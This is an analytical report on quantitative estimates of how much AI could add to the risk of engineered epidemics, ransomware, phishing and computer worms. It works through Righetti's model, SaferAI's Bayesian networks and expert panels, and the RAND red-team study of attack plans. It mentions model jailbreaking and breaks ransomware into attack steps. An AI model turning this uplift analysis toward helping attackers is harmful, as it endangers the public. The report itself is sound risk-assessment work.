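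Righetti bases his estimate of deaths on studies of natural epidemics over the past few centuries. They imply averages of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths in most cases, and he chose 2.5 million. Much of the average comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without those extreme cases, the averages fall to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. An attacker might choose a virus because it is easy to make, which would lower the toll, but the intent to cause harm would raise it.

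### Working the model by hand

Righetti ran Monte Carlo simulations, drawing each input at random from a range many thousands of times. Multiplying the central values by hand gives similar probabilities. For science graduates with AI, the calculation is:

people able to carry out an attack = 20 million × 11% × 26% = 572,000

attacks per year = 572,000 × 0.06 per million = 0.034

yearly chance of an epidemic = 0.034 × 20% = 0.69%

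The same steps for all three groups give the following.

| Group | Able today | Yearly chance today | Able with AI | Yearly chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 20,000 | 0.12% | 40,000 | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 0.03% | 572,000 | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 52,000 | 0.01% | 520,000 | 0.21% |
| Total | 124,000 | 0.16% | 1.13 million | 1.14% |

The totals are close to the simulated results of 0.15% and 1.05%. Today, about three-quarters of the risk comes from trained biologists, who are few but more capable and, in Righetti's judgement, more likely to try. In the AI scenario, nearly four-fifths comes from people without a biology doctorate.

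Righetti describes the scenario as a rise of 10 percentage points among science graduates, but he changes other inputs as well. He assumes that an AI able to do this would also double the success rate of trained biologists and raise that of everyone else from 0.1% to 1%. He further assumes that more people would try once success looked more likely, so he doubles intent in both of the less trained groups. Adding the changes one at a time gives:

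| Assumption | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Today | 0.16% |
| Laboratory success of science graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success of the other two groups also rises | 0.69% |
| Intent also doubles among science graduates and everyone else | 1.14% |

The effect the first trial would measure accounts for only about a third of the increase. The rest comes from effects that Righetti considers likely but that no laboratory trial of science graduates could detect. A developer whose model produced exactly a 10-point rise could not conclude from the trial alone that the model had raised the yearly risk to 1%.

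The second trial, on planning, has no visible effect on the numbers because operational success stays at 26%. Righetti explains in a footnote that if 11% of science graduates could make a virus instead of 1%, the successful ones would be less exceptional and so worse at everything else, but AI help with planning would roughly make up the difference.

### Changing one input

The next table reruns the hand calculation with a single input changed each time. "Novices" means science graduates and everyone else together.

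| Change | Today | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1.14% |
| Operational success of novices is 50%, as in Righetti's text | 0.20% | 1.96% |
| Intent among novices is 0.001 per million, as in his appendix, and doubles with AI | 0.12% | 0.28% |
| Intent among biology doctorates is 0.03 per million, the bottom of his range | 0.05% | 0.92% |

The third row matters most. With the intent rate from Righetti's own appendix, AI would slightly more than double the risk instead of multiplying it by seven, adding about 0.16 percentage points a year rather than almost a full point. The appendix rate may be too low, because it relies on recorded plots and counts of people with extreme beliefs, but better laboratory trials will not show which of the two rates is right.

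In the last row, by contrast, lowering the intent of trained biologists cuts today's risk by two-thirds but barely changes the risk with AI. An expert who thinks today's risk is small can therefore agree with Righetti about the risk with AI while estimating a much larger proportional increase.

Righetti's sensitivity analysis varies laboratory success and intent among science graduates. Raising laboratory success to 10%, with everything else at today's values, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising intent to one person per million, about 33 times his central value, leaves them below 33,000. Raising both brings them above 100,000, because more people try and each is more likely to succeed. He concludes that ignoring such interactions could lead to a large underestimate. Nobody has measured whether easier methods attract more attackers, but assuming that they do is enough to raise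 the hand-calculated risk from 0.69% to 1.14%.

He also considers a worse scenario, in which AI or another technology helps identify a virus that could spread as widely as COVID-19. He raises the chance that a release starts an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. Most of the increase in expected deaths comes from the higher toll, so comparing the two scenarios by probability alone would miss it.

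### What "expected deaths" means here

Multiplying the central values by hand gives about 4,000 deaths a year today and 28,000 with AI, twice Righetti's published figures. This is probably because he reports the median of his simulations. His range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million. He uses a lognormal distribution for this input, which has a long tail of high values, so the median is 1 million but the mean is about 2.7 million. A typical draw is therefore well below the 2.5 million used in the hand calculation.

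This matters because expected harm is a mean. Righetti's 90% interval for the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the simulated results are also roughly lognormal, their mean is about four times their median, or close to 58,000 deaths a year. The same calculation for today gives about 8,000, so AI would add around 50,000 expected deaths a year rather than 12,000. The higher figure depends on the most extreme draws, which are the least understood.

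The dollar figure also depends on the value assigned to each death prevented. Righetti uses $8.75 million, following American government practice, so 12,000 deaths come to $105 billion. His appendix also lists a value of $3 million, based on data from rich and poor countries, which would reduce the total to $36 billion. He leaves economic losses out of the headline figure. He estimates these at about $570,000 per death, so including them would add only about $7 billion.

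### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, gave their own range for every input, and then gave an overall judgement that could differ from the model's output. Afterwards they saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own. Righetti reports that their medians mostly matched his, though some were lower. The difference is larger for the risk that AI adds.

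| Source | Yearly chance today | With AI | Deaths per year today | With AI | Difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Median of all 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Median of the six specialists | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |

By this measure, the specialists expected AI to add a sixth as many deaths as Righetti estimated. At his value per death, that is about $18 billion a year instead of $105 billion. The comparison is rough because it subtracts one median from another. The specialists' medians are also hard to reconcile, because the chance of an epidemic triples while deaths rise by only 40%. With six people, one changed answer can shift a median considerably.

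The individual answers varied much more than the medians. For some inputs, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. Reviewers' uncertainty also grew at each stage of the calculation. Their typical high estimate was about 10 times their typical low estimate for the number of people, 100 times for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 times for expected deaths.

Some reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become terrorists, partly because they tend to be better off, while others argued they were more likely. One reviewer did not believe AI could solve a lone attacker's technical problems, but another thought its effect would be stronger than most people expect. Several did not raise their estimates of intent in the AI scenario because they considered the change too speculative. Some expected trained biologists to cause far more deaths per attack than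 novices, whereas Righetti uses the same toll for everyone. If these reviewers are right, adding large numbers of capable novices would increase deaths by less than his model implies.

The review is a useful check on Righetti's reasoning, but the agreement does not independently confirm his estimates, because the reviewers had already seen his numbers and people tend to stay near a figure they have been shown. Righetti also co-authored the Forecasting Research Institute study with the 0.3% baseline, and the institute recommended the five superforecasters from among that study's participants. He says he did not know the panel's overall estimate when he made his own, and he kept his reviewers' answers anonymous.

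### The missing estimate with safeguards

Righetti estimates only the risk before mitigations, because he wants to help decision-makers judge what mitigations would be worth. He writes that several existing measures could substantially reduce the risk, including filtering out dangerous conversations, removing hazardous material from training data and restricting who can use a model. But he doesn't estimate how much any of them would reduce it, so neither the 1.0% nor the 14,000 deaths is an estimate of the risk after mitigations.

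A reader can still use the model to calculate how a mitigation would change the risk if its effect were known. If safeguards blocked half of AI's help to science graduates, so that 6% could make the virus instead of 11%, and nothing else changed, the hand-calculated risk would fall from 1.14% to 0.82%. The reduction is modest because the scenario still includes AI's help to the other two groups and the higher rate of attempts.

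If better screening of DNA orders instead halved operational success in every group, the risk with AI would fall to 0.57%, and the risk today would fall from 0.16% to 0.08%. Screening has the larger effect in this example because it also hinders attackers who use no AI. Both reductions of one half are invented, and the model cannot show whether any real safeguard would achieve them.

### Scores for attack plans

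Righetti took his planning threshold from a red-team study that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in full in 2024. Teams of three played the attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using language models. Expert judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale. RAND found no statistically significant difference between the plans written with and without the models.

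That result is now mainly of historical interest because the models dated from 2023. It also didn't rule out that the models helped, since a study with few teams can miss a modest effect. The scale is still useful as a common measure. Teams with only the internet averaged about 3.5 out of 9, rated "problematic". Righetti set his threshold at 7, rated "satisfactory", for plans that science graduates write within two weeks with AI.

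Scores of this kind can rank plans. If the same judges give one group's plans an average of 7 and another's 3.5, they consider the first group's plans better, and repeating the exercise with newer models could show whether AI's help is growing. But the numbers stand for verbal descriptions, so a plan that scores 7 is not necessarily twice as likely to succeed as one that scores 3.5. The invented example below gives two sets of probabilities that fit the same scores equally well.

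| Score | Chance of success, first version | Chance of success, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 60% |

Both versions rank the plans in the same order, but a rise in score from 3 to 7 would multiply the chance of success by three in the first and by 60 in the second. To learn which is correct, researchers would need to know how often real plans with each score succeeded. More careful scoring would not help, and there are far too few cases of biological attacks to calculate those rates.

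Averaging scores can also hide a weakness that would make an attack fail. If judges give one plan 5 for both biology and logistics, and another plan 9 for biology and 1 for logistics, both plans average 5. But an attack fails if either part fails, so the second plan may be almost worthless. Unlike scores, the probabilities of separate steps can be multiplied to account for this, provided each is conditional on the success of the steps before it.

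Righetti uses the score as a trigger for a scenario and estimates operational success separately, rather than treating the score as a probability. If he had assumed that doubling the score from 3.5 to 7 also doubled novices' operational success from 26% to 52%, the hand-calculated risk in his scenario would have risen from 1.14% to about 2%, with no evidence for the change. Walsh made a similar unsupported assumption when he treated OpenAI's test scores as chances of success.

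A laboratory trial, by contrast, measures a frequency. If 11 of 100 science graduates make the virus, the formula can use 11% for laboratory success, after an adjustment for differences between trial volunteers and people planning a real attack. The other five inputs remain unknown. The Active Site trial, which found no significant benefit from language models in mid-2025, is evidence about laboratory success only.

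### Scores for biological tools

Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) distinguished the danger of general-purpose language models, which can spread existing knowledge to more people, from that of specialised biological design tools, which may increase what already skilled people can do. They thought this combination made it difficult to govern both with one approach.

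Righetti's formula is better suited to the first danger. It counts how many more people could do what experts can already do, so an AI that gives a million novices that ability greatly changes the result. A design tool that only a few hundred specialists can use would hardly change the number of capable people. It would instead affect the chance that a release starts an epidemic and the number of deaths, which are the inputs Righetti changes in his worse scenario. These inputs are also harder to test safely, because researchers cannot release a new virus to see how far it spreads.

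Researchers have begun by classifying such tools. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes work by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, towards a "risk register" for monitoring AI-powered biological tools. A register can help officials decide which tools to examine first, for example by comparing what each can do and who can obtain it. To turn an entry into a yearly risk, researchers would need the rest of Righetti's chain, including how many people could use the tool, how many would want to misuse it and how often they would succeed.

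Neither the red-team scores nor a register of this kind gives the probability of an attack or an expected number of deaths. Forest Crawford, a RAND statistician, estimated such probabilities as one of Righetti's six specialist reviewers. His answers are part of the anonymous results, so they cannot be compared, as a RAND estimate, with Righetti's 1.0% or the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.4%.

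## Building cyber risk estimates from attack steps and benchmarks

Unlike estimates for engineered epidemics, estimates for cyberattacks can start from records of real losses and ransom payments. In December 2025 SaferAI used such records to build nine models of cyberattacks. Each model estimates the dollars lost per year to attackers with no useful AI, to attackers with the best AI of late 2025, and to attackers with a hypothetical AI that had mastered two tests of hacking skill. SaferAI assumes the attackers can use the AI without restriction, so all of its estimates are of risk before mitigations.

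SaferAI followed the example of nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first study to estimate the probability of reactor accidents step by step. Critics attacked the study, and the commission rejected part of it in 1979. But the study had traced much of the danger to seemingly minor faults, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such faults. SaferAI expects its own first estimates to be wrong too, and published its assumptions so that others could correct them.

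A second reason to estimate risk numerically is that regulators can set numerical limits. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, which require a failure that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators cannot enforce such a limit on AI until someone can estimate the risk in the same units.

### Six steps and nine scenarios

SaferAI's method has six steps. Researchers choose the scenarios, divide each into factors, and estimate every factor for a world without AI. They then choose tests of AI ability that seem relevant to each factor, ask experts how the factor would change if an AI could pass harder and harder tests, and combine the answers in a simulation. The formula for each scenario has four factors:

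expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per success

SaferAI graded attackers, who can be individuals or organised groups, on a five-level scale from RAND. Level 1 is an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend, level 3 is a team of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and level 5 is the best unit of a leading state. SaferAI combined these levels with types of target and attack, and kept the combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI.

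| Attacker level | Target | Attack | Expected loss with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small firms and regional banks | Invoice fraud by email | Rises most |
| 2 | Small organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion | Rises |
| 2 | Small and medium firms | Theft and sale of login details | Rises |
| 3 | Banks, shops and telecoms firms | Overloading of online services | Rises |
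| 3 | Small and medium firms | Ransomware | Rises |
| 3 | Large firms | Ransomware | Falls |
| 4 | Mid-sized electricity company | Sabotage | Rises |
| 4 | Large electricity company | Sabotage | Rises |
| 5 | Defence contractor | Espionage | Falls |

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Seven of the nine scenarios show an increase, but eight of the nine rely entirely on estimates by a language model. The two decreases probably result from errors in the method, as explained below.

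### Multiplying steps and combining routes

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, SaferAI divides it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 aims, such as getting into a network. SaferAI includes an aim in a risk model only if failing at it would end the attack, then multiplies the probabilities of success at each step.

Multiplying the chances of passing each step works only if each probability assumes that the attacker has passed the step before. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the attacker has a 90% chance of passing each one against the half of firms with weak defences, but a 10% chance against the other half. Averaged over all firms, the chance of passing each step is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives 25%. The true chance of passing both is 41%, because most attackers who pass the first step are facing a weak firm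 and will probably pass the second. SaferAI therefore asks for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. In this example, that is 82% for the second step, and 50% × 82% gives 41%.

Some steps offer more than one route. In the invented attack below, the attacker can pass the second step in either of two ways and has time to try both:

chance at step 1 = 50%

chance at step 2 = 40% + 30% − (40% × 30%) = 58%

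chance at step 3 = 80%

chance of success = 50% × 58% × 80% ≈ 23%

The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases where both routes would have worked. The calculation assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently, so 58% would be too high if the same careful firms block both. If the attacker has time for only one route and picks each equally often, the second step has a 35% chance of success and the whole attack has a 14% chance.

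If an AI doubled the weaker route's chance of success from 30% to 60%, an attacker who can try both routes would pass the second step 76% of the time. The whole attack would then succeed about 30% of the time. In this example, successful attacks increase by less than a third because the attacker already had another route and still has to pass the other steps.

### A baseline for ransomware against small firms

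SaferAI has published the fullest figures for ransomware attacks on firms with roughly 75 to 250 employees. It counts nine steps that can fail, with chances between 50% and 90% when attackers have no useful AI. Together they give a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds technically, whether or not the victim then pays. The other factors are 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group per year and a loss of about $815,000 per success:

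10 × 200 × 6.4% × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

SaferAI rounds the loss per successful attack to $0.8 million and gets a total of $102 million. Either figure is about a five-thousandth of the $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for all cybercrime. Most of the loss per successful attack is the $650,000 cost of recovery. The ransom adds only $165,000 on average, because SaferAI assumes that 30% of victims pay, at about $550,000 each. An AI that made criminals better at negotiating would therefore raise the total less than one that made the damage harder to repair.

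The number of attempts is the weakest of these inputs, because criminals don't publish their failures. SaferAI arrived at 200 attempts by weighing three rough calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400. The first considers how many attacks a team of ten could carry out. The other two divide the number of successes a group seems to have or need by an assumed success rate of 10%. With the model's own rate of 6.4%, they would give about 550 and 625, both above 500, the upper end of SaferAI's 90% range. Using 550 attempts would raise the baseline loss to almost $290 million.

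SaferAI checked the result against criminals' income. If everyone working in this part of the ransomware business earned as much as the groups in the model, ransoms would total about $600 million a year worldwide. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. This suggests that the baseline has the right order of magnitude, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the calculated loss.

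### From a test score to a change in risk

SaferAI reviewed more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for measuring AI ability) and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had rewarded people for reporting. Both were far from solved at the time, so the experts could consider AI more capable than any that existed. Once models solve every task, though, the scores can no longer distinguish between them.

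Each factor in the ransomware model depends on one of the two benchmarks. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and asked what the factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. For Cybench, they ranked tasks by how long the fastest human team had taken. BountyBench had no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the rankings and asked a cybersecurity expert to check some of them.

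Some benchmarks are more relevant than others to the factors they are used to estimate. Finding flaws in real software is plausibly relevant to breaking into a company. But SaferAI also uses Cybench to estimate the size of the ransom, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles may indicate how well an attacker could encrypt the victim's files. SaferAI acknowledges that ransom payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

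Real AI models also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result at the time was five solved tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks sum to 105, and including the fifteenth would exceed 113. SaferAI therefore treats the AI of late 2025 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them, along with three much harder ones.

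This is a reasonable way to turn an uneven record into one number, but the number depends on how the tasks are ranked by difficulty. For the version based on human experts, SaferAI had to use a different task to represent the AI of late 2025. SaferAI ranks that task 13th in one part of its paper and 16th in another, and at 16th the task would be too hard to qualify under SaferAI's rule.

### Nine experts and one scenario

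SaferAI used a Delphi study to estimate AI's effect on ransomware against small firms. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They answered a survey alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered again. Each round had 50 questions, covering ten factors and five tasks from each benchmark. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

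The workshop discussion shows why a better benchmark score need not mean much more crime. Some experts expected AI to bring in new attackers, especially where law enforcement is weak. Others argued that the main barrier to joining the ransomware business is money and reputation, which AI can't supply. They noted that the ransomware gang LockBit had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI could also allow more attacks by speeding up the technical work, but a group that attacks more often may draw more police attention.

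The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, perhaps partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. The disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave a value with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

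One might expect an expert whose estimate is far from the group's average to give a wide range, because the others could be right. SaferAI measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. Those experts may still be right, but the width of an expert's range is a poor guide to how much weight the estimate deserves.

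### Simulating one expert at a time

SaferAI stores each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked uncertain quantities in which the probability of each depends on those feeding into it. It fits a curve to each expert's range for each factor and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. The products form a distribution of possible yearly losses.

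Taking all the factors from one expert preserves the connections between that person's estimates. Suppose two experts agree on 100 attempts per group and a loss of $1 million per success. One expects 10 groups with a 5% chance of success, which gives $50 million a year. The other expects 40 groups with a 20% chance, which gives $800 million. Their forecasts average $425 million. If half the simulation's draws instead combined one expert's number of groups with the other's chance of success, those draws would give $200 million, which neither expert believes, and the average would fall to about $313 million.

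The method leaves out some connections between factors. The simulation draws each factor separately within one expert's answers, so a run with an unusually high chance of success is no more likely to have a large number of attackers. In reality, more criminals would probably launch attacks if attacks became more profitable.

### Language models as estimators

The human study took eight weeks per scenario, so repeating it for the other eight scenarios one at a time would have taken more than a year. SaferAI instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to answer as five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. SaferAI used a single round of estimates because adding a second round in early experiments had not changed their quality much. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

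SaferAI also ran this procedure on the small-firm ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human panel's. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the loss, its estimates were up to 70% lower.

Multiplication makes such differences larger. If the estimated probabilities of five steps were each 6% too low in relative terms, the estimated chance of success would be about 27% too low. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the loss per success were each half the human estimate, the total would be an eighth of the human total. In SaferAI's comparison, the human answers implied a much larger increase in total risk from AI, in places more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be far too low,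 although with only nine human experts, the human answers may not be more accurate.

The language model also made logical errors. Its risk estimates sometimes fell as the tasks got harder, which should never happen because an AI that can solve a harder task is assumed to be able to solve all the easier ones. Its five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because they were all the same system with different instructions.

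A related problem helps explain the two scenarios in which AI appears to reduce losses. The simulated experts did argue that the AI tools of 2025 might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and this lowers the mean even when the best guess goes up. For quantities, SaferAI uses a curve whose mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

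Suppose the most likely baseline value is 10, with a range of 2 to 100. The mean is (2 + 40 + 100) ÷ 6, or about 24. If an estimator says that AI would raise the most likely value to 12, with a range of 8 to 16, the new mean is only 12. The most likely value has risen by a fifth, but the mean has fallen by about half because the estimator left out the small chance of a very high value. These results therefore don't show that AI makes espionage or attacks on large firms less harmful.

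The same problem weakens another of SaferAI's findings, that there is no clear evidence AI would lead ransomware groups to move from small firms to larger, better-defended ones. The large-firm scenario is one of the two with the suspicious decrease, so comparing it with the small-firm scenario cannot show whether AI would cause this shift.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues more generally for using language models in this way, because they are cheap enough to use widely and fast enough to keep up with new threats, and because other researchers can repeat the procedure. The paper reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the estimates of language-model panels and known benchmark results. A high correlation means that the estimates tend to be higher where the true values are higher, but they could still all be too high or too low. A panel whose estimates were all half the correct values would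 have a perfect correlation of 1, and underestimating quantities is the problem SaferAI found.

### How much the ransomware estimate rises

For ransomware against small firms, SaferAI reports the language model's estimate of the most likely value of each factor. Multiplying these values by hand, as in the baseline calculation, gives the following.

| | No useful AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that has mastered both benchmarks |
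|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of technical success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Loss per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

By this calculation, the AI of late 2025 multiplies losses by about 2.5, and the more capable AI by almost 6. Each of the four factors at most roughly doubles, but they all rise and the formula multiplies them together. SaferAI's simulation gives lower central values with very wide ranges.

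| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| AI that has mastered both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

AI more than doubles the estimated loss when the figures with and without AI use the same method. The $103 million here is not directly comparable to SaferAI's baseline of $102 million. The baseline is a product of most likely values, while the $103 million is the most likely result of a simulation with a lopsided distribution, which is usually much lower than such a product.

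SaferAI's full results for the nine scenarios compare means, whereas the charts in its public summary show medians. In the human experts' version of this scenario, a few very high outcomes pull the mean above three-quarters of the simulated results. Multiples quoted from this work are therefore ambiguous unless they are labelled as comparing means or medians.

SaferAI also calculates how much each factor contributes to the increase. Because the factors multiply, it compares the logarithms of their changes, which add. In the hand calculation for the AI of late 2025, the chance of success accounts for 59% of the increase, the number of groups for 20%, the loss per success for 13% and the number of attempts per attacker for 8%. No factor is consistently the largest contributor across the nine scenarios, but attempts per attacker are never the largest. The language model's explanations include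 the risk of getting caught and a lack of equipment.

SaferAI describes its results as illustrative and advises against basing decisions directly on the figures without further validation. It considers them more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks or attack stages deserve attention first. This is sensible, but comparisons also need checking, because the apparent decreases show that even the direction of a result can be wrong.

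These models will be difficult to validate. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and yearly statistics showed no change, researchers would know to review the model. Smaller predicted increases are much harder to check. The extra $154 million a year in the hand calculation is about 0.03% of all cybercrime losses, far too little to see in global figures. Researchers would need data on this particular kind of ransomware. When SaferAI published its models, it had not yet compared them with records of real incidents.

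### Where a safeguard would enter

SaferAI assumes that attackers either get past a company's safeguards or use a model whose weights they can download and modify. It left safeguards out of its estimates because even leading models were vulnerable to jailbreaking in 2025. It suggests that later estimates could include the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access.

That probability should apply only to the harm that AI adds. If attackers had a 30% chance of getting access to the AI of late 2025, the hand calculation would become:

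loss with safeguards = loss without AI + access × loss added by AI

= $104 million + 0.3 × $154 million ≈ $150 million a year

Multiplying the whole $258 million by 0.3 would give $77 million, which cannot be right because it is less than the loss without AI. The 30% is invented, and it would have to apply to every AI of similar ability, including freely available ones.

A safeguard might also block only some kinds of help, in which case its effect should be applied to the separate factors. A company could block an entire category of dangerous requests and still reduce the risk very little. For example, if a safeguard removed all of AI's help with getting into the network but nothing else, that step would return from 66% to its baseline of 60%, and the yearly loss would fall by only 9%, to about $234 million.

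The models also hold the victims' defences constant, because SaferAI expects attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. That expectation is plausible for a small electricity company, which may take years to replace old equipment, but less convincing for large software companies, which can use AI to find flaws in their own products. Better defences would lower every attacker's chance of success, so the estimates may be too high in scenarios where defenders adapt quickly.

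### Asking for the total directly

When SaferAI presented the work on an online forum in 2026, one critic argued that building estimates this way might be unnecessary. He would instead show cybersecurity experts a new AI model, describe everything it could do and ask them to estimate the yearly damage. Scores on two benchmarks give much less information than that, and he doubted that they were much use for judging the likely impact of a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in 2026. SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the work's main limitation, and said it was working on adding other evidence, including more realistic tests and records of incidents.

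The two sides disagreed more about long chains of estimates. SaferAI said that narrow questions were easier for its experts to answer and agree on. It also cited a textbook on expert judgement, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 that favoured breaking a question into parts. The critic replied that easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, because experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the researchers' choice of formula hides that disagreement.

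SaferAI answered that experts who disagree about a total may be imagining different attacks, such as one on a small shop and one on a hospital. A narrow question makes it more likely that they are all estimating the same thing. But SaferAI conceded that it did not know whether the gain in accuracy on each part survives when the parts are multiplied together. A shared bias would compound. If experts overestimated each of nine steps by 10%, the estimated chance of success would be about 2.4 times too high.

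The critic's strongest point was that the formula leaves out some effects. If attacks became very profitable, many more criminals might start making them. If losses grew, companies would spend more on defence and governments might intervene. An expert estimating the total can account for these effects, at least roughly, but an expert estimating one step for one kind of attacker cannot. SaferAI accepted that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they are static. It could add links between the factors, but experts would have to estimate how strong those links were, and poor estimates might make the result worse.

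Unlike a single total, a breakdown shows where the risk comes from. A forecast that AI will add $154 million a year in ransomware losses doesn't help a company decide what to protect. In the human experts' version of the ransomware model, the stage at which attackers fail most often changes as AI improves, which could affect where defenders spend money. SaferAI says it would like to ask for totals as well and use them to check the detailed models, but it had not had the time or money. Until someone makes that comparison, the forum discussion gives good reasons to doubt both methods but little evidence on which is more accurate.

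### A Bayesian network for phishing

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity also propose using Bayesian networks to estimate cyber risk, mainly to decide when an AI model's risk becomes unacceptable. They found that most AI companies define their limits by what a model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish, and that these limits are only weakly based on evidence of harm. They argue that a limit should be a number with stated uncertainty, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to it.

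Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain money or passwords. It covers how AI could make these messages more convincing and personal and let criminals send more of them, and how it could help block them. SaferAI's models, by contrast, leave out any improvement in defences.

A simple invented network shows how the method works. Suppose criminals use AI to write 30% of phishing messages, and that 10% of those succeed, compared with 4% of the rest. The overall success rate is:

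0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4% = 5.8%

A Bayesian network can also work backwards from evidence. If a message has succeeded, the chance that AI wrote it is 3% ÷ 5.8%, or about 52%, up from 30% before anyone knew the outcome. Investigators could use new cases to revise their estimate of how much AI contributes. SaferAI's networks calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but they don't contain enough information to work out, for example, how success at one step changes the chance of success at another.

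The same diagram can include a mitigation. If a filter stops half of the AI-written messages that would have succeeded and 80% of the others, the overall success rate falls to about 2.1%. AI-written messages then account for nearly three-quarters of the successes, so the obvious next step would be to improve the filter against them.

Jackson and colleagues present their phishing network to illustrate the approach and do not propose a definitive threshold. The network's values should not be quoted as estimates of how much phishing AI causes, or of how much would remain with safeguards in place.

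## Estimating damage from AI-enabled computer worms

SaferAI modelled attacks on one victim at a time, but a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine, so a single release can infect hundreds of thousands of computers within hours. In July 2026 Halstead and Righetti published estimates of how much AI could add to the damage from worms. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI had given many individual hackers an ability that few besides states have today.

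Under that assumption, the median chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Both results also assume that anyone can download the AI and use it without safeguards, so they describe risk before mitigations.

### What past worms cost

The estimates cover only worms that wipe, lock or corrupt data on many machines. They exclude worms that can adapt after release, such as the AI-driven prototype described in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Researchers kept that prototype in an isolated virtual environment.

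Halstead and Righetti start from a list of 17 major worms released between 1998 and 2023, four of which damaged data. Individual hackers seem to have released many of the early ones, but better security later made such attacks too difficult for them. The only two worms on the list since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, which North Korea and Russia released in 2017, within months of a leak of powerful hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. This suggests that a shortage of such tools is the main thing stopping less skilled attackers.

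Published estimates of damage from worms are unreliable. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mostly on an academic study by Crosignani and colleagues, which found that eight companies reported losses of $1.8 billion and their customers lost about $7.3 billion more. The study leaves out Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections occurred, but it also counts sales that rival firms may have picked up. Scaling up a Ukrainian minister's claim about the cost to his country gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion.

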